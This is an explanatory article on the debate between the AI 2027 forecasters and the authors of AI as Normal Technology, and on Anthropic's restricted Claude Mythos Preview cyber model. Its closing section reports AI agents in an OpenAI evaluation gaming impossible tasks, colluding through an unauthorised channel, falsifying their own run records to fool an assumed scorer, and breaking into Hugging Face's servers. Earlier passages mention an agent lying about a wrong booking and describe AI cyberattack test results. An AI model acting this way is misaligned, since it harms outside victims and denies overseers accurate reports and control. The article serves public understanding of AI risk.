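In the summer of 2025 Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, drafted the group's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its main objection is that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome the limits described in the essay. It also disputes six of the sceptics' claims. Kapoor and Narayanan thought Alexander had misunderstood what mattered to them and declined to reply point by point, but that September they addressed several of his arguments in their newsletter, which they had just renamed AI as Normal Technology after the essay.

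The first dispute is about how quickly AI spreads. Alexander argues that the boldest users set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious. Millions of people kept asking Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, for facts after it called itself "MechaHitler" following an update in July 2025. Alexander, who is a doctor, cites a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. They could simply open a chatbot, so hospitals never had to approve a complicated product. He also cites a survey in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

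Kapoor and Narayanan reply that diffusion depends on how much people use a tool and for what, not just on whether they have access to it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot to help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Kapoor and Narayanan answer well on medicine, but they don't address Alexander's other point, that his scenario requires quick adoption only by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces.

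On the speed limits to AI progress, Alexander observes that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took decades because the software needed far more examples. He sees no reason why future systems should need so many. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that some delays have nothing to do with learning. Even a brilliant researcher has to wait to find out whether patients in a ten-year trial survive. But such delays limit only some kinds of power, since writing software or breaking into a computer requires no clinical trial.

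The third claim is that superintelligence is either meaningless or impossible. Alexander grants that intelligence is hard to define, but argues that size is too, and nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is bigger than a person. He also asks why human performance should be the limit. In 1980, a writer might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but Philip Tetlock later identified much better amateurs, and others found ways to combine their judgments. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that they never tied human ability to biology. Better polls, training and software all improve people's forecasts, and they think a trained team with simple tools can forecast nearly as well as the available data allow. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appeared, and it can be tested.

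Alexander accepts control without alignment for weaker systems, and a mediocre version of it helps humanity survive in one branch of *AI 2027*. He thinks it would fail against a superintelligence, much as a good password protects people from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about their own staff's loyalty. Narayanan later answered indirectly in a July 2026 lecture in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* He said that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, whether or not the AI was aligned, and he wants laws to prevent it. That's a reasonable goal, but alignment is a second line of defence in case the laws fail.

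The fifth dispute is about what Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative risk, where nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category. They put nuclear war in a different one, because observation can't settle in advance whether a war will happen.

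Alexander is right that this distinction doesn't work. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. Narayanan and Kapoor also take the erosion of social trust seriously, though nobody has a precise model of that either. Alexander compares them to people who thought in early 2020 that a global pandemic was too speculative to prepare for. He admits he chose a case in which the worriers were right, but says that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if it didn't exist.

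Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to plan for what comes after the world they describe, because planners at the start of the industrial revolution could not have foreseen computers. Alexander guesses that they think this is 50 to 100 years away, and answers that people often regret having ignored slow problems such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. The comparison is imperfect, because scientists understood the mechanism of both problems fairly early, whereas nobody yet knows what to prepare for if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

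Alexander also disputes their view that safety research concentrates too heavily on dangerous capabilities. He says papers on concerns such as bias outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major conferences. Silva and Oduro later found that little of the safety research they counted was about catastrophe, which helps explain how both sides can believe their concerns are neglected.

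### What the two teams agree on

In July 2025 members of both teams attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. They spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. That November they published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who belongs to neither team, wrote the first draft.

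Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the AI 2027 team that AI will be more or less a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Both teams define strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that AI would not be a normal technology if somebody developed and deployed such systems within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their theory would then have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think such a system could learn what it needs only through long contact with the real world. They expect people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

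Both teams also thought AI might match or beat experts on nearly all the standard tests by 2027 or 2028 and still fail to book a flight to Paris in 2029. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient flight but won't book London by mistake and then lie about it. People who watch the same systems can report such different things partly because an AI with a high average score can still occasionally fail in ways that no competent person would.

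The two sides agree that alignment remains unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous. They also agree that current systems must not have autonomous control of things like nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and a government that understands the technology. So the sceptics in this debate don't regard talk of misalignment as a sales pitch, and the forecasters of catastrophe don't think today's AI is close to taking over.

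The two sides still disagree about whether a laboratory could produce strong AGI by automating its own research. In a footnote to their September 2025 article, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. Discussing that possibility in Seoul, Narayanan distinguished a company that automatically tests thousands of small changes to a model from one that replaces the creativity of the worldwide research community. Such testing could make AI faster and cheaper without making it more inventive, because software can check speed automatically but nobody has a clear test for creativity.

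### Reliability in 2026

Narayanan's team has tried to measure why capable systems disappoint the people who deploy them. An agent that scores 70 per cent on a benchmark may succeed every time on 70 per cent of tasks, so an employer can give it only those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably three times in ten on every task, which makes it almost useless without supervision. None of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguished between these two cases. *What will be left for us to work on?* reports that models released over about two years improved greatly in accuracy, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

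Narayanan also explains why faster coding need not put programmers out of work. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's job. The rest is deciding what to build, testing, installing and maintaining it, and taking responsibility for what goes wrong. If AI did the coding instantly and everything else took as long as before, the engineer would finish only 1.5 times as much work. AI could raise output further by helping with the other two-thirds, but Narayanan thinks those parts are growing.

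In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Google disclosed that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, but it had released neither the prompt nor the code, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied existing work. Kapoor and his colleagues still treated the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck, and they asked for independent researchers to run similar tests.

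### Scoring the predictions

The prediction about persuasion has done badly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their prediction was only about persuading people to act against their own interests. Donors give up money, but often to a cause they are glad to support. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor chose persuasion as an example of a task at which people were already close to the limit, and professional canvassers could not have been close to it if AI was nearly three times as effective.

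The forecasting prediction is also in doubt. An AI system has since won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which forecasters answer questions about current events. But most of its rivals were self-selected individuals, not the trained teams that Narayanan and Kapoor specified, and luck plays a large part in a single tournament. A fair test would compare a trained team using simple software with the best AI over several hundred questions. The team would have to work without language models, since otherwise any improvement in AI would count as an improvement in the team and the prediction could hardly fail.

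*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical post on LessWrong, had already called these predictions false or soon to be false. Its author still thought Narayanan and Kapoor were probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market would be unrecognisable in 2035. The figures on adoption and output mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view so far. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok both discussed the US Census Bureau's survey of whether firms use AI, and the consultancy McKinsey published its own survey, *The state of AI in 2026*. In September, MIT Sloan reported a study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang.

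| Source | Use of AI | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 18% of American firms, rising to 22% eight months later | Not part of this question |
| McKinsey | 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier | Share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37% |
| Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Coding activity rose by up to 180% | Software releases rose by 30%, with no matching rise in downloads |

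Programming is the best example of the sceptics' theory because AI has spread faster there than in any other occupation. Programmers produced much more code and somewhat more software, though public demand for the software apparently didn't grow. But large firms are adopting agents quickly, and eighteen months of data can't confirm or refute a theory about change over decades. The payroll evidence on young workers doesn't settle the question either.

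These figures are also weaker evidence against *AI 2027* than they appear. Both teams had agreed that diffusion through the economy would be fairly gradual before strong AGI, so both expected insurers and hospitals to adopt AI slowly. The *AI 2027* scenario depends on what happens inside AI companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that adoption would stay slow where mistakes have serious consequences. Most hospitals and courts do seem to be cautious. But Albania announced its chatbot minister even though the chatbot lacked the long record of success in smaller jobs that Narayanan and Kapoor assumed a government would require. This exception doesn't refute a claim about what is usual, but a single reckless government might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

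In February 2026 the AI Futures Project also compared its own scenario for 2025 with what had happened. It found that progress on the things it could measure had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of its predictions about the general course of events were on schedule. If progress ran at that pace from April 2025 onward, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. Some events came early, such as the US Defense Department's signing of contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in July 2025, more than a year sooner than in the scenario.

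The forecasters had already moved their estimates later before that. When they published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen thought there was an even chance of strong AGI by 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively. By November 2025, those dates had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. They deserve credit for publishing numerical forecasts that could prove wrong, which Narayanan and Kapoor have mostly declined to do. But the scenario's title still suggests a date that none of the three considered the most reasonable guess by then.

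An essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about what 2026 would look like suggests how both teams could be partly right. Kapoor and Narayanan call its technical predictions eerily accurate, and say he has conceded that its predictions about society were mostly wrong. Their own predictions, by contrast, have so far been better on the economy than on what AI can do.

### One policy under two theories

In 2026, the AI Futures Project published the policy it would prefer, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion and spend about a decade on alignment, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. Neither country would have to trust the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that they would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and locate all existing ones.

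If *AI 2027* is roughly right, governments would have to act before anyone deploys the final product, because the most dangerous period begins inside a laboratory and lasts months. Ordinary defences wouldn't help much, since the AI systems guarding a power grid might be as misaligned as the ones attacking it.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the same agreement would do harm. It would give two governments lasting power over who may use computing power and for what, to prevent something that would not have happened anyway. Doctors and engineers would wait longer for useful tools, and society would get less practice in dealing with them. The controls might also fail if someone found a cheaper way to train a model, and a country that had relied on the controls would then face the new abilities all at once.

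An economist might try to choose between these views with a calculation. Suppose the agreement sacrifices 1 per cent of everything people value, and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all of it. The agreement is worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above 2 per cent, since half of 2 per cent is 1 per cent. Someone should therefore sign if they put the chance at 10 per cent, but not if they put it at 0.1 per cent. If the concentration of power raised that loss to 10 per cent, the threshold would rise to 20 per cent.

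Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck, but nobody has either kind of basis for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. Estimates differ by orders of magnitude, so the result of the calculation mostly reflects the opinion behind the estimate used. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Alexander replies that they don't apply this test to discrimination by AI, which they want governments to prevent. He also thinks that officials have to decide somehow, and that declining to estimate a risk often means treating it as zero.

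Kapoor and Narayanan gave a fuller account of when governments should restrict technology in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but not of safety. Thompson had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal at all. By their summary, he concluded that its unforeseen abilities justify extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan want a stronger justification for any measure that acts before harm has occurred, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

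Plan A clearly meets the first description. The second description fits misuse better than misalignment. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the model's developer is at most indirectly responsible, but if the model escapes control, the developer built what did the damage. Whether the third description applies would depend on whether legislatures approved the agreement.

Kapoor and Narayanan support their caution with the history of encryption. The American government once restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released encryption software, arguing that criminals would use it. Officials and courts later removed most of the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. Software that finds security flaws faster than any person has also been freely available for years, and defenders gained more from it than attackers did. Kapoor and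 Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful, and that hospitals, schools and small public agencies are badly defended now.

*AI as Normal Technology* concedes that its argument about slow diffusion doesn't cover attackers, who need no organisation's approval to use a new tool. It proposes obstructing the later steps of an attack instead. A would-be bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts much of the case that AI could help people cause mass deaths but reaches a similar conclusion about policy. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that strict controls would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

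Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience has a political weakness. It needs money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, and the American government is bad at all three. A president can restrict a few companies much more quickly. Paul Ohm notes in Jotwell that Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to drastic measures doesn't extend to laws on harms that AI is already causing, such as deepfakes.

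Some policies make sense under both theories. The two teams agree on audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and screening DNA orders would be useful even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* applies this approach to slowing AI development. It recommends preparing now for a slowdown, even though the benefits of one are uncertain, and restricting only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm.

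A government could, for example, record where large numbers of AI chips are without limiting what anyone does with them. This would have little downside if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and nobody could enforce Plan A without it. Kapoor and Narayanan might still hesitate, because they fear that governments which acquire the means to restrict technology will keep finding reasons to use them. They ask those who favour such powers to state in advance where they would stop.

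## Claude Mythos Preview and products called too dangerous to release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, a month before Kapoor and Narayanan wrote about freely available tools for finding security flaws. Anthropic said the general-purpose language model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and decided not to put it on general sale. Critics called the announcement marketing by fear. Unlike most warnings from AI firms, this one was about something other people could check.

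Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven organisations that received access at launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted defenders to repair as much as they could first.

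Anthropic said it had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been present for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

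Anthropic could describe the flaws in those two programs because their makers had already repaired them. Describing unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers, so for many of these the company instead published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had already written the document in April. But the hashes didn't show how serious the flaws were, or whether there were really thousands of them.

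### What happened with GPT-2

OpenAI had made a similar announcement in February 2019 about GPT-2, a model that Bender and Koller later tested. The company published only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure, but much of the press reported that the model was "too dangerous to release". OpenAI then published larger versions in stages. Two recent graduates released their own replica of the full model that August, and OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

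Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion wrote in an April 2026 Straits Times column, *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, that nothing happened after GPT-2's release except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building. That is a fair account of GPT-2, whose text tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs. But better models did make fake text easy to produce, and by 2023 Bender, Gebru and their co-authors were themselves warning about a flood of synthetic media. OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2, but it had identified a real kind of harm several years early.

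The precedent is a good reason to be sceptical when an AI firm says its new product is too dangerous to sell, but it is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic was right. OpenAI's warning was hard to check in advance because the harm from fake text depends on what millions of writers and readers do with it. Anthropic's claims about browser flaws are easier to check, because the people who maintain a browser can find out whether it has a particular flaw.

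### Doubts about the motive

Olson calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". By her account, executives have moved on from human extinction to warnings about jobs and cyberattacks, and now offer solutions along with the warnings. She cites research going back to the 1940s which found that people, especially educated or sceptical ones, are easier to persuade when a speaker admits the weaknesses of his case. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

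Olson is suspicious of the company's motive but undecided about the model's capability. She calls the company's evidence "unsettling" and says that, without any insight into the model, it is hard to judge how far the warning was scaremongering.

Bender goes further in the BBC article "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". She said such warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", and that firms use the fear of a machine that destroys humanity to draw attention away from "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) repeats her remarks. Her second complaint doesn't fit Project Glasswing very well, because Anthropic was warning about attacks on hospitals, banks and power grids, which criminals and hostile states already carry out. The word "unsubstantiated"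 was fair when the announcement appeared on 7 April, but much less so by the middle of May, when Anthropic published its summary.

AI firms also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what went wrong. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) points out that the cards are voluntary, though they look like the compulsory warnings on medicines. In the card for GPT-4, OpenAI told a frightening story about the model and left out the human prompts and help it had received. The magazine suggests that such stories are the best advertising a company could have. Leaving out the human help misleads readers about what the model can do, whether or not anyone meant the card as advertising.

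The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an article with another explanation, that executives call their products dangerous because it helps keep regulators away. The usual charge of regulatory capture is nearly the opposite, that executives do this to obtain regulation.

The terms of Project Glasswing give the critics some support. Anthropic offered a free trial to some of the world's most valuable business customers. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Amazon and Google had also invested in Anthropic, so they weren't neutral judges of its product. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin as saying that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months. A company growing that fast could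 afford to hold one model back, especially if doing so made the company look powerful and responsible.

But a company that sincerely believed its model was dangerous might have done much the same. It would have wanted to give browser and operating system makers early access and to tell everyone else to install updates quickly. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction was justified in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

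Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes why such disputes recur. AI companies use their own models weeks before the public does and see early signs of later ones months ahead, so they often warn about something nobody else has seen. Because they are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build it, outsiders have strong reason to distrust the warnings, and few ways to check them when they are issued.

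### Doubts about the capability

Gary Marcus focused mostly on what the model could do rather than why Anthropic had spoken. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, published the day after the announcement, he argued that the tested software had been easier to attack than it would be in practice, because a protective barrier called a sandbox was switched off. He added that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified test, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. He still thought the demonstration proved that governments and engineers needed to prepare.

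His argument about freely available models relies on experiments by AISLE, a security start-up, which reported that even small models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But recognising a flaw in a passage that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

The computer scientist Cal Newport also saw what he calls solid incremental progress. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, he notes that language models have been finding software flaws for years, and that Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent on a well-known security benchmark, against 66.6 per cent for Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By these scores, the new model missed about half as many problems as the old one. But Anthropic later revised the older model's score to 74 per cent, which makes the gain smaller than Newport thought.

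In May Marcus returned to the subject after METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, published a new estimate for Mythos Preview. METR times how long skilled people take over various software tasks, then works out how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. For Mythos Preview the answer was at least 16 hours, and many people on social media panicked. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, made several objections:

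- Success half the time is a low bar, and the scores are much worse at 80 per cent. Unreliability has always been the main fault of such systems.
- METR tested software tasks only, so its graph doesn't show that a model can do most things a person can do in 16 hours.
- Some of the recent gains probably came from connecting models to conventional tools, such as programs that run and check code, and these tools help less in subjects where nothing can check the answer.
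- Exponential growth doesn't last. A baby that doubles in weight in four months will not keep doubling until it leaves for college.
- On a broader index of AI capabilities, Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend.

Marcus is right that the graph shows little about general intelligence. He also grants that the model is "awfully good at coding" compared with earlier ones, and Anthropic's warning was about skill with code. A system could be useless at discussing a new film, one of his examples, and still be good at breaking into computers.

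His point about reliability matters more to an employer than to an attacker. A bank can't use software that gets half its transactions wrong, but an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83 per cent. But failed attempts may alert a defender, which would make later ones less likely to work.

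The evidence most awkward for Anthropic came from Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program used by a vast number of devices. He had no competing product to sell, and he knew the code better than almost anyone. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Posting on social media as bagder, Stenberg concluded that the hype so far was "primarily marketing", since he saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

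### What outsiders found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks since 2023. It built a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to fully control, and it estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which test one skill at a time. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them.

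AISI then received a newer version, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. With so few attempts, luck alone would have given the newer version a lead that large nearly one time in five if the two versions had been equally good. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which neither its predecessor nor any rival had completed, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in three of ten.

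In these tests, AISI placed the model inside the network and told it to attack. The network had no defenders and lacked much of the protective software that real networks have, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

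The May results also weaken Marcus's complaint about reliability. AISI had six puzzles that it expected to take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. There were only six, and they were self-contained exercises. But while Marcus saw room for improvement on METR's tasks, none was left on these puzzles, which made it difficult for AISI to measure better performance.

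Mozilla had evidence from real software, its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that its engineers fixed 271 security flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found, after fixing 22 that they had found with Claude Opus 4.6. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the announcement in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) and called this "an extraordinary number". Mozilla was working with Anthropic, so it was less independent than AISI, but a browser maker gains little by exaggerating the number of flaws in its browser.

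Mozilla judged the model as capable as the best human security researchers, but said it had found nothing an elite researcher could not have found. It was more optimistic than Anthropic, reasoning that attackers have long had an advantage because they need only one flaw while defenders have to worry about all of them, and that this advantage shrinks if defenders can find nearly every flaw cheaply. In May, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) described AI-written security reports from only a few months earlier as mostly "unwanted slop" that was easy to produce and time-consuming for volunteers to check. A critic who called AI bug-hunting useless in 2025 would have been largely right at the time, but that view was badly out of date by the following spring.

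Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made the fullest attempt to reconcile all this in its review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review treats finding a flaw and exploiting one as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. This is consistent with Marcus's remark that the model was close to trend on a broader index, because a model can be ahead in one subject and ordinary in others.

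Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded across 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had just given defenders up to $100 million worth of searching, and an older model might also have found many of these flaws with that much use. Several AI tools had already searched curl, and Mythos Preview found almost nothing they had missed, which fits Stenberg's view that earlier tools were already very good. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in finding flaws came mainly from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious, which saves people a lot of checking.

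Epoch AI also pointed out that the comparisons sceptics had drawn between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. The sceptics had noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that its launch caused no disaster. AISI's first test also used the early version, so it understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic was restricting.

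Critics who doubted the model's capabilities were right that the announcement made a fast but continuous improvement look like a sudden break, and that nobody had shown the model could defeat strong defences. But they were wrong if they meant that the announcement had little substance, because most of what Anthropic said about the model held up in outside testing. The label "criti-hype" therefore doesn't fit people who took the warning seriously.

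### The wider release

Anthropic began selling models of the same class on 9 June, nine weeks after saying it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. According to mythos.one, an unofficial site about the models, the public version, Claude Fable 5, passes high-risk requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The version for trusted partners, Claude Mythos 5, lacks those safeguards in some fields. Epoch AI described Mythos 5 as modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyberattack tests.

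Critics could fairly see this as a familiar product launch, in which a few weeks of scarcity came before the sale. But Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to sell such models at scale, once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous output. It also continued to restrict the full abilities, and on 6 October it introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, with the original partners in a tier called Specialized Access.

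The release therefore couldn't test the original warning as GPT-2's did. OpenAI eventually released the full GPT-2, so people could see that the predicted widespread abuse did not follow. The public never received the unrestricted Mythos. If Fable 5's users caused no disaster, that might be because the danger had been exaggerated, because the safeguards worked, or because defenders had used their nine weeks well. Epoch AI thought that if the full abilities became widely available, people would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

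Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that one of the maintainers of his project, curl, applied in October to have Anthropic scan its code regularly for flaws, and that the first automated message arrived on 5 November. He had called the hype marketing, but that didn't commit him to thinking the tool was useless.

### How much a seller's warning is worth

A simple calculation shows how a reader might weigh a warning from someone with a product to sell. The numbers are invented for illustration, not estimates for Mythos Preview or any other model.

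Suppose a company announces that its new model is dangerous. Before hearing this, a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model of this kind is dangerous. She believes the company would issue the warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real, and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't, because warnings are good publicity. Out of 100 such models, 30 would be dangerous, and the company would warn about 27 of them. The other 70 would be safe, and it would warn about 42 of those. So 27 of the 69 warnings would be true, and the reader should raise her estimate from 30 to 39 per cent.

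Then an independent tester reports a result that is eight times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The odds before the test were 27 to 42, and multiplying the first number by eight makes them 216 to 42, a chance of 84 per cent. The test raised the chance by 45 percentage points, compared with nine for the warning.

Different assumptions change the numbers, as the next table shows.

| Assumption | After the warning | After the test as well |
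|---|---|---|
| As above | 39% | 84% |
| The company would warn just as often without any danger (90%) | 30% | 77% |
| Warning costs the company sales, so it would rarely do so without danger (30%) | 56% | 91% |
| The reader starts at 5% instead of 30% | 7% | 39% |

In the second row, the company's warning is pure marketing, and the reader's estimate of the chance of danger stays at 30 per cent. Showing that a warning is pure marketing therefore doesn't show that the product is safe. In the third row, the warning carries more weight because it is expensive to give. Anthropic gave up some sales by restricting its model, but only for nine weeks, and it received a great deal of publicity in return, so it belongs somewhere between the first and third rows.

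The reader also has to decide what "dangerous" means before she can use the calculation. AISI's result is much more likely if Mythos Preview can take over a small, badly defended network than if it can't, so it is strong evidence for that claim. It is much weaker evidence that the model could bring down a well-defended bank, since a model might take over such a network and still fail against the bank. She also can't multiply by eight every time another encouraging report appears, because several of Anthropic's partners were using the same model with the same free credits, and their reports would tend to be right or wrong together.

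AISI could run its tests only because Anthropic gave it the model. Under a voluntary system, a company that expected an embarrassing result could refuse, and the public might never learn that anyone had asked.

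## The Hugging Face break-in and the question of who acted

When AISI tested Mythos Preview, it put the model inside a simulated network and told it to attack. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a real company, though nobody had told them to. The company, Hugging Face, runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, released their own report the same day, after OpenAI let them work on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

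### What the investigators found

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests that measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone and break into one target using one specified flaw. An unreleased research model powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

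ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way, which they had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages in a shared internal system. Greenblatt's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task.

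The agents could have submitted the resulting answers for full marks. But in the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, they assumed that an automatic scorer would read the record of each run and reject any answer obtained by the wrong route. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, including falsifying their own records, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to defeat. "The agents did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score," OpenAI wrote in a post quoted in MINT Research's *Inside the 1,200-agent operation that attacked Hugging Face*.

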